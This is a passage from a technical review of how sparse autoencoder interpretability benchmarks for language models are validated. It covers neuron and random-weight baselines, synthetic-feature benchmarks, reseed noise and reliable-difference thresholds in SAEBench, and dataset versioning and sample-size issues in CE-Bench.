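The first results came in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents had higher automated interpretability scores than the alternatives they tried, especially in early layers. All the scores fell when they used only random text fragments and left out those with the strongest activations, but the latents still scored highest.

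In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, Anthropic researchers checked examples by hand for 50 random neurons and 50 random latents, and found the neurons much less interpretable. The latents also weren't copies of neurons, since for 82% of them the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, replaced reading with a formula that needs neither descriptions nor a judge. They used natural texts that already had labels, such as news articles sorted by topic. For each unit and each of *k* concepts, they estimated $f_i$, the distribution of the unit's activation on texts about concept *i*. The unit's separability is the normalised Jensen-Shannon distance between these distributions:

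$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$$

*H* is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *D* is 0 if the unit's distribution is the same for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The separability score is the average of *D* over all units.

Suppose a latent is either on or off, and it is on for 80% of texts about sport and never on for texts about business. The mixture *M* is on 40% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.97. The entropies for sport and business are 0.72 and 0, which average 0.36. The difference between 0.97 and 0.36 is 0.61, and its square root is 0.78. A latent that is on for 40% of both kinds of text would get 0.

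Latents scored higher than neurons on all five datasets. On DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 classes, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.405, an autoencoder with 16,000 latents scored 0.621, and one with 65,000 scored 0.680. The gain was smaller on texts labelled by emotion, where neurons scored 0.322 and the two autoencoders scored 0.431 and 0.446.

Part of this gain may come from sparsity. Fereidouni and colleagues set *D* to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept, so a latent that fires on a single text in the whole dataset gets a perfect score. Rare latents could also score well by chance. A latent that fires once in each of the 14 classes, with a different strength each time, is about as unspecific as a latent can be, but its 14 distributions may hardly overlap, depending on how one estimates them. Scoring an untrained autoencoder with the same L0 would show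 how large this effect is.

The formula also gives the maximum score to a unit that fires weakly on sport and strongly on business. Fereidouni and colleagues count such a unit as possibly monosemantic, because its activation level identifies the concept. The image study *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* instead reduces every activation to on or off, to penalise latents that encode several concepts at different strengths.

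Some evidence suggests that the separation is useful. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove single concepts from the model by damping activations in the range typical of each concept. This was more precise on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, whereas setting whole units to zero worked better on latents in only 19 of 40.

### Which neurons?

The "neurons" in that study are entries of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. Most claims about neurons instead concern the MLP, the part of each layer that expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result.

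*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this choice has made neurons look worse than they are. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of the expanded vector, which favors using single entries for single purposes. This no longer holds after the MLP compresses the vector, but earlier comparisons often used that compressed output.

They tested this with minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents" (followed by "are") and "The parent" (followed by "is"). They ranked units by their contribution to the right verb, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. They needed about a hundredth as many units to preserve the model's behaviour when they used the expanded vector instead of the output. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough, which is comparable to the number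 of latents required.

This measures how few units carry a behaviour, and a unit that is important for agreement could also respond to five other things. Still, it means the 0.405 on DBpedia is probably not the best possible score for neurons.

### Do neurons do as well as latents?

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) ran SAEBench on MLP neurons in five models and found scores in a similar range to those of latents. The table shows two of the metrics for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few well-chosen units. Absorption occurs when a general latent misses specific cases, so a lower score is better.

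| Units | Sparse probing | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Neurons, only the ten most active | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.007 |

Neurons score only 0.019 below latents on sparse probing. But a random model, which has learned nothing, scores only 0.029 below neurons, and guessing would score about 0.5. Because the test barely separates a trained model from a random one, the small gap between neurons and latents is weak evidence that they are equally good. The absorption scores have the same problem, since neurons get a perfect score and the random model nearly does.

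SAEBench's interpretability metric also has a narrow useful range. Latents averaged 0.782 in this comparison, while a judge that always answers "no" can score 0.71 on a sparse latent.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test that gives scores more room to differ. Half of the 20 passages activate the unit, so guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary small model scored 0.565, and making the model much wider raised this to 0.667. When a model of that width was built so that only a few neurons could be active at once, its neurons scored 0.866. This test can therefore distinguish kinds of neuron, and those in the ordinary small model scored only slightly better than guessing.

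How strongly a neuron fires seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, and kept only the strongest activations on each token. On the Sort Eval, Anthropic's test of whether a judge can tell two units apart, neurons did about as well as latents when the examples came from the top of their activation range, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range.

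Neurons also lack some very specific concepts, and a probing score can hide this. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each one. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but in the text that activated each neuron most strongly, it almost never fired on the phrase it was chosen to detect. The chosen transcoder latents fired on the phrase in their own most strongly activating text for 75.6% of phrases.

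In late layers of Gemma 3 1B, only 5.9% of transcoder latents are near-copies of neurons, matching one in both input and output directions, but they account for 57.9% of all latent activations. This conflicts with the 82% in *Scaling Monosemanticity* less than it seems to, because that figure counts latents regardless of how often they fire, and those latents came from an autoencoder, which isn't trained to reproduce an MLP's output.

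*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds units from groups of MLP neurons, and these units perform about as well as latents on interpretability benchmarks. Overall, neurons are a much stronger baseline than the early comparisons suggested, but latents still have an advantage on weak activations and narrow concepts.

### Autoencoders with random parts

If an autoencoder's score reflects what it learned, preventing it from learning should lower the score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this in three ways:

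- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so each latent reads the activations along a random direction. Training sets only its threshold and the decoder.

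These are the results for one design on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

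(Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave the others alone. Korznikov and colleagues give the soft-frozen interpretability score as 0.87 in their abstract.)

They conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this compares the autoencoders with the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline matches them on every metric. Across their models and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The gaps are often small, though, which is a concern for anyone who treats a high score as proof.

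The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, and it can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 could still detect that feature fairly well. Their stricter versions are therefore more convincing. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the sparse probing score fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68.

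The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for contrastive text because contrastive tests measure when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The two decoder baselines still learn when to fire, so it isn't very surprising that a judge can make sense of their examples. Far fewer latents were interpretable with a random encoder.

### Models that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, a judge read a description of the latent and decided whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated it.

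The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored worse in the smallest. The difference in the smallest model fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues included another control that scored near chance, so the test isn't simply broken. They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so the model had no consistent information about which word was in its input. A randomly initialised model does have that information, because its vector for "Tuesday" is always the same, even though it is meaningless. An autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on that vector, and "the word Tuesday" is then an easy description to write and to judge.

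To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy again. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as expected if those latents track more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The autoencoders therefore differed in a way that the interpretability score did not capture. Heap and colleagues say that their result concerns the scores, and that autoencoders may well capture much more from trained models.

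Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAEBench on Pythia-1B, with more reassuring results. Trained models generally scored significantly higher than the random model. The one exception was a test of whether removing the latents for one concept affects only that concept. Karvonen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting that result, because classifiers on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, which has less room to fall.

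The two findings are compatible if the differences are real but small, as in the sparse probing results from Ye and colleagues. SAEBench also evaluates much more than how easily latents can be described, and a random model could produce latents that are easy to describe but useless for most other purposes.

### Activations with known features

All of these controls show what a score should be higher than. They can't show how close an autoencoder is to the right answer, because nobody knows which features a language model really uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this by generating the activations themselves, with no text or language model involved. (Chanin also ran the SAEBench audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*)

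Their benchmark is a much larger relative of the toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. For each sample, a program decides which features are present, gives each a strength $c_i$, and adds them up:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where *b* is a constant. About 34 features are present on average. Some tend to occur together, and many belong to a hierarchy, so that a feature like "orchid" can be present only when "flower" is. Researchers train an autoencoder on the vectors *a* and compare its latents with the true features.

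This makes it possible to compute precision and recall exactly, rather than estimate them from a sample of contrastive texts. It also means nobody has to write texts or judge whether they contain the feature. Suppose the "flower" feature is present in 1,000 samples, and a latent fires on 600 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall (here the same as sensitivity) is 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

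The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was available. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers because the autoencoders have no labels and only 4,096 latents for four times as many features. The classifiers were also tested on the 4,096 most frequent features, while each latent was scored on the feature it matched best.

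Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could also change one property of the data at a time. They reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the features interfere more. One design, which picks its latents one after another, then reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features worse. With a real language model, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. Knowing the true features still doesn't settle which design is best. When the same team ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and a slightly different measure, Matryoshka ranked last of four designs.

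Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. An autoencoder that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where some features may not be directions. Passing is weaker evidence of success on a real model, since nobody knows how many features such a model has or how strongly they are correlated. The benchmark also contains no text, so it can't test a description, a generator or a judge.

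### Controls in contrastive text tests

Published accounts of contrastive text tests report few of these controls:

| Test | Comparisons reported |
|---|---|
| Contrastive Eval, 2024 account | Six autoencoder variants |
| CE-Bench | Other autoencoders; parts of its own formula, including sparsity alone |
| FADE | Neurons and latents |

The neuron comparison is worth making because, in FADE, neurons had higher average Clarity than latents but lower Purity when the same method produced the descriptions. Anthropic also compared neurons with latents in its later work on cross-layer transcoders. But neither the original account of the Contrastive Eval nor CE-Bench includes an autoencoder with random parts or an untrained language model.

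The untrained model could be an awkward control for the Contrastive Eval. Any two different sentences differ in their tokens or token order, and a latent that fires on one word is the easiest kind for a judge to predict. If Heap and colleagues are right that random models mostly yield such latents, an autoencoder for a random model might score as well as or better than one for a trained model. CE-Bench could have a similar problem, because a latent for the word "no" can produce a large difference between two stories even if the model has learned nothing. Any such control should have the same L0 as the autoencoder under test, because sparsity alone ranks autoencoders about as well as CE-Bench's stories do.

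*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* shows that a contrastive test can pass this kind of check. The test's score on pairs of images that differ in one attribute fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. The study also measures how well latents match the labelled attributes in ordinary images. It subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size from this measure, because a larger autoencoder has more latents that could match an attribute by luck.

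A CE-Bench user could do the same subtraction, since the benchmark also takes the best result from thousands of latents. An autoencoder with random weights needs no training. The frozen versions each took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card in Korznikov and colleagues' set-up, but a benchmark's developers would have to train them only once for each language model and layer.

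## How much do dataset versions and construction choices change the scores?

Subtracting an untrained autoencoder's score only makes sense if both scores come from the same stories, so the dataset release matters for CE-Bench. The paper links to a dataset named "contrastive-stories-v4", which suggests at least three earlier releases. Gulko and colleagues don't describe these or compare scores across them, so it is unknown how much CE-Bench scores change between releases. There is better evidence on related choices, mainly from an audit of SAEBench that measures how scores change with the random seed, the training run and the size of the test.

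### What the CE-Bench papers record

Gulko and colleagues name GPT-4.1 as the generator in the dataset section but GPT-4, an older model, in the limitations section. GPT-4.1 is probably right, since they also name it in the first version of the paper. Neither version gives the generation date or the sampling settings. The printed prompts also omit an instruction, included with the public dataset, to use no more than 200 words, so someone who followed only the paper might get longer stories.

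The example about the Apex Computer and the Null Device may come from an older release. The paper gives the numbers of four other stories, which are in alphabetical order: 443 for "atomic nucleus", 1316 for "digital signal", 1463 for "elder brother" and 2680 for "majority". These are roughly where the words would fall in an alphabetical list of 5,000 pairs, so "computer" should be between 443 and 1316, but the paper calls it the first pair in the dataset.

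The filters are hard to reconstruct too. They were meant to keep subjects that an average English speaker knows, yet the public dataset includes *Air France Madame*, an airline magazine. In at least one public copy, the second story of one pair is blank. One blank story would barely affect an average over 5,000 pairs unless the code mishandles it, since the average activation over zero tokens is undefined. A later release might fix it, and users would need to know.

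The first version of the paper lists Matryoshka among its six autoencoder designs, while the later version excludes Matryoshka and lists a gated design instead. The autoencoders were probably the same, with one design mislabeled, because two results are identical in both versions. The sum of the contrastive and independence scores ranks 70.12% of autoencoder pairs the same way SAEBench does, and sparsity alone ranks 70.92% that way. Replacing one of the six designs would almost certainly have changed these figures.

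The reported results are probably not min-max scaled. Only the later version mentions scaling, but the 70.12% did not change, and scaling the two scores separately should have changed at least a few rankings.

Changing the formula had a large effect in one case, when Gulko and colleagues summarised the latents by counting outliers. Agreement with SAEBench was 72.34% with the first version's fitted formula and 56.29% with the second version's fixed weights. The weight on sparsity matters less. In the first version, they also tried (*C* + *I*)/2 − *S*, which gives the same ranking of autoencoders as *C* + *I* − 2*S*. It agreed with SAEBench on 74.82% of pairs, at most 2.5 points less than the formulas with smaller sparsity weights in the later version.

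### Why a new release needs a rerun

If a new release changes some of the stories, the scores for the pairs containing them will change. In CE-Bench, the scores for other pairs can change too, because the independence score compares each latent's activation with its usual level across the whole dataset.

In the earlier example, the restaurant latent had a sum of 1.7 and a usual sum of 0.1, a gap of 1.6. Suppose a new release of the dataset adds many subjects connected with food, and the usual sum rises to 0.5. The gap falls to 1.2, although the soup stories, the language model and the autoencoder have not changed.

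A new release can also change which latent determines the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a neuron can seem to mean different things in different corpora. Latents have a similar problem. When Ma and colleagues searched for reasoning latents, maths traces and general traces produced mostly different candidates. If CE-Bench replaced its fiction with news reports about the same subjects, some latents that now stand out would probably no longer do so, and others would take their place.

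The SAEBench audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), happens to include a measured example. Chanin tested a public autoencoder with 16,000 latents at the usual settings, and later with smaller ones to save computing time:

| Test | Usual settings | Smaller settings |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 (1,000 latents) | 0.790 (200 latents) |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.871 | 0.858 (fewer datasets) |
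| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.287 | 0.208 (one dataset) |

For the last two tests, the remaining datasets may simply be harder. The drop in the interpretability score is more surprising, because 200 random latents should have about the same average as 1,000. With the usual settings, the score had a standard deviation of 0.003 between runs. Using a fifth as many latents should raise this to about 0.007, and the score of 0.790 is an average of three runs, so a drop of 0.030 is hard to explain by sampling. Something else in the set-up may have differed. Comparing the 0.790 with somebody else's 0.820 would wrongly suggest a difference between autoencoders.

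### The smallest difference worth reporting

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's tests to check whether they give the same score when repeated, whether they track the right answer when there is one, and whether they can distinguish between autoencoders.

For the repeats, he treated every test like the interpretability test, with five runs on one autoencoder (65,000 latents, for Gemma-2-2B). Any spread in the scores is reseed noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin uses the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. The smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95% level is then

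$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

This is the source of the 0.016 threshold for automated interpretability. If one autoencoder scores 0.84 and another 0.83, a single run of each isn't enough to say which is better.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With *S* runs of each autoencoder, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

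which is about 2.3 *s* for three runs and 1.5 *s* for five. (The paper prints 1.6 *s* and 1.0 *s*, which are too low according to its own formula.) For automated interpretability, five runs of each autoencoder would bring the threshold down to about 0.006.

Chanin also repeated the interpretability test on a fixed set of 1,000 latents, so that only the language models' answers could vary. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on this autoencoder, but changed by 0.001 or less on three others. The noise is small, and much of it usually comes from the language models' answers, though the choice of latents sometimes adds to it.

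The threshold applies only to the particular autoencoders being compared. It doesn't account for random variation in training, so even when a gap of 0.02 between two autoencoders is reliable, it may not reflect a reliable difference between their designs.

### Can the tests tell autoencoders apart?

Chanin trained four deliberately different autoencoders and scored each one at 28 points during training. He calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each test. The signal is the spread between the autoencoders' average scores, and the noise is how much each autoencoder's score fluctuates around its smooth trend between checkpoints. At a ratio of 1, the differences between autoencoders are no larger than these fluctuations.

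The table combines these ratios with the reseed results:

| Test | Average score | Reseed noise (*s*) | Reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
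| Targeted probe perturbation, ten latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

The ranges cover several settings of a test. For comparison, plain reconstruction error has a ratio of 14.2. Automated interpretability scores change little with reseeding, but their signal-to-noise ratio is poor, so they don't separate the four autoencoders well.

A harder experiment compared four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one training setting. This comparison is closer to what developers do, since most proposed improvements are small. Chanin trained each variant three times and split the variation in every score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints.

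Only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between variants. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are two settings of the larger probing test and one part of RAVEL, a test of causal editing. Variants accounted for 16% of the variation in automated interpretability scores, which is weak evidence of a difference, while changes between checkpoints accounted for 72%. Those changes can include real improvement during training as well as noise.

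For nine of the scores, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. Chanin calculates that randomly chosen winners would all differ 38% of the time, so this adds little to the other results.

The tests also ranked the autoencoders differently. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 on the four very different autoencoders and 0.08 on the Matryoshka variants. So a developer who reports several SAEBench scores for similar autoencoders shouldn't expect the same autoencoder to score best on all of them.

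### The two tests that fail

The audit recommends against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation at all. Both involve training classifiers, setting some latents to zero and measuring the effect on the classifiers.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a profession classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman. This classifier can rely on gender alone. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much closer the classifier gets to one trained on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation starts with classifiers for several professions and removes the latents that matter most for one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.

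When targeted probe perturbation removes ten latents, its scores vary so much when the test is reseeded that the smallest reliable difference, 0.039, is larger than the average score. When it removes 50 or more, the score falls during training for all four autoencoders. The spurious correlation removal score also falls during training for all four with 500 latents, and for two of them with the usual ten.

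A falling score isn't proof of a bad test, because more training could make an autoencoder worse in some respects. Feature absorption, for example, follows from the training loss. The results on synthetic activations are harder to excuse. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and compared each test's ranking with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones:

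| Test | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten latents | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 |

He also built an artificial autoencoder with exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 most frequent features. At the usual setting, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal. This is a flaw in the test, because every feature in the test was among the 4,096.

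This weakens some earlier results. Karvonen and colleagues used a test of this kind when they found that wider autoencoders are often worse at removing one concept without damaging another. Their results on absorption don't depend on that test.

Automated interpretability has no entry in the table because synthetic activations have no text for a language model to describe. The audit shows that its scores are repeatable, but can't show that they are right.

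The interpretability test does not detect whether latents contribute the right directions to the reconstruction. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real autoencoder, so that each latent fired as before but contributed the wrong direction, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The Contrastive Eval and CE-Bench would also miss this fault because they look only at activations. The test does at least respond to when latents fire, since an encoder with random weights and almost the same L0 scored 0.694.

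### Why more datasets help

The larger probing test is the most reliable one in the audit. It uses 113 datasets instead of five, and it uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in the classifier, which means trying several strengths and keeping the one that works best on held-out parts of the training data.

With one latent, the standard deviation across reseeds was 0.009 in the smaller test and 0.001 in the larger one. If each dataset contributes independent noise of about the same size, going from five datasets to 113 should divide the noise by √(113/5), or about 4.8. That would reduce 0.009 to about 0.002, so the added datasets could account for most of the improvement. Chanin credits both changes but didn't test them separately.

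With five latents, the improvement was only from 0.003 to 0.002, so the smaller test is already fairly stable, and a developer with little computing time might reasonably use it.

Adding more kinds of text to a contrastive test serves the same purpose as adding more datasets. CE-Bench covers a thousand subjects, but all its texts are short stories from one generator. Splitting the same number of pairs among stories, news reports, dialogue and instructions would make the average score depend less on any one kind of text.

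### SAEBench as the reference

CE-Bench treats SAEBench's interpretability scores as the truth, so noise in those scores limits how well any rival test can agree with them. If the true scores of a group of autoencoders have a standard deviation of σ, and both scores and noise are roughly normal, a perfect test would rank this share of pairs the same way as a single SAEBench run:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

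With *s* = 0.004, the results for two assumed values of σ are:

| Spread of true scores (σ) | Best possible agreement | Pairs closer than 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 71% |

CE-Bench's 77% agreement is below both limits, so reseed noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But a large share of the individual comparisons are too close for a single SAEBench run to settle, so a match or mismatch on one of those pairs is weak evidence about whether CE-Bench is right.

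It would be better to report agreement separately for pairs that differ by more than 0.016, which Gulko and colleagues could do with the scores they already have. If CE-Bench got 95% of those pairs right and about half of the others, it would be a good substitute for SAEBench's test. If it got 77% right in both groups, it would be making mistakes on clear cases, and its agreement on the close ones would need another explanation, such as sparsity.

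### How many pairs are enough?

CE-Bench has no judge and no random choice of latents, so running it twice on the same stories should give the same score. The score is still uncertain because the team could have drawn different subjects and the generator could have written different stories.

This uncertainty is easiest to calculate for a test that counts correct answers. Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 independent pairs right. The standard error is

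$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about eight points, and the true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

If a second autoencoder gets 85% on another 100 pairs, the margin on the difference is about 10.5 points, roughly twice the five-point difference. Testing both autoencoders on the same pairs reduces the margin. If the first is right and the second wrong on four pairs, the reverse happens on nine, and they agree on the other 87, the difference is still five points but the margin falls to seven. Anthropic's list has about a hundred concepts, which may partly explain why the Contrastive Eval couldn't distinguish between the newer designs, although each pair can test several latents.

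CE-Bench's 5,000 pairs would give a much smaller margin of error if they were independent, but they come in groups of five on the same subject. In the public dataset, all five first stories for "3D printing" praise fast and precise printers. The second stories vary more, describing precise cutting machines, robots that dismantle a building, a crude machine that ruins a block of metal, and a worker carving a rough stool by hand. The independence score, which depends on the topic, may therefore vary less within a subject than the contrastive score does.

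If the correlation within a subject is 0.3 (an assumed figure), the 5,000 pairs are worth 5,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2,270 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 48% wider than a calculation that ignores the grouping would give. The correlation also determines the best way to expand the dataset:

| Correlation within a subject | Current dataset | Ten pairs for each of 1,000 subjects | Five pairs for each of 2,000 subjects |
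|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,570 | 5,260 | 7,140 |
| 0.3 | 2,270 | 2,700 | 4,550 |
| 0.6 | 1,470 | 1,560 | 2,940 |

Doubling the number of pairs per subject and doubling the number of subjects both require 10,000 pairs in total. If pairs on the same subject have a correlation of 0.3, the first option increases the effective sample size by only 19%, while the second doubles it. Gulko and colleagues had about 16,000 candidate subjects after filtering, so new ones shouldn't be hard to find.

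Anyone can estimate the correlation by running CE-Bench on one autoencoder and comparing the variation within subjects to the variation between them.

### What a release should record

A user needs enough information to tell whether two scores come from the same test, and to rebuild the test if necessary. For a contrastive dataset, that could look like this (the release is invented):

| Item | Example |
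|---|---|
| Generator | Exact model version, date of generation, temperature |
| Prompts | Full text, including general instructions such as word limits |
| Filters | The code, plus a list of subjects that people removed by hand |
| Random seeds | One for drawing subjects, one for the order of the pairs |
| Checksum | A short code computed from the file, which changes if any character does |
| Change log | "Replaced one blank story. Rewrote 212 pairs that repeated wording from the prompt. Subjects unchanged." |

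The seeds don't make a commercial language model repeat its output, so the stories themselves have to stay available. Old dataset releases should also stay available, because nobody can rerun an earlier comparison without them.

Software versions also need to be recorded. Chanin found that an update to a widely used library for language models had broken SAEBench's RAVEL test, which he fixed by patching the code. SAEBench's software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, points users to a frozen copy of the code, with fixed versions of every dependency, that reproduces the paper's results. Chanin's runs on one public autoencoder came within 0.012 of the published scores on eight of nine measures. The ninth, spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, differed by 0.042.

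### Comparing two releases

It is easy to measure the effect of a new release by running the old and new versions on the same autoencoders. These could come from the more than 200 autoencoders, covering seven designs, that Karvonen and colleagues have published. A good set would include an untrained autoencoder and several groups whose members have the same L0, so that agreement between the releases can't be due to sparsity alone.

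Suppose four autoencoders with the same L0 get these invented scores:

| Autoencoder | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| B | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| C | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| D | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Every score has risen by about 0.5, so B's 3.2 on the new release doesn't make it better than A, which got 3.1 on the old one. B and C have also swapped places. To check whether the swap matters, the developers can draw subjects at random with replacement, recalculate the difference between B and C, and repeat this a thousand times. If the difference typically varies by 0.2, the gap between B and C was too small to rank them on either release. If it varies by only 0.02, the new stories really do raise C's score relative to B's, and the developers should find out which stories cause this.

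When a release changes the generator, the subjects and the prompts together, it is difficult to tell which change affected the scores. Changing one at a time is more informative, for example by having a new generator write stories for the old subjects from the old prompts. Running that version on the panel would also give the first direct measurement of how much CE-Bench scores depend on GPT-4.1.
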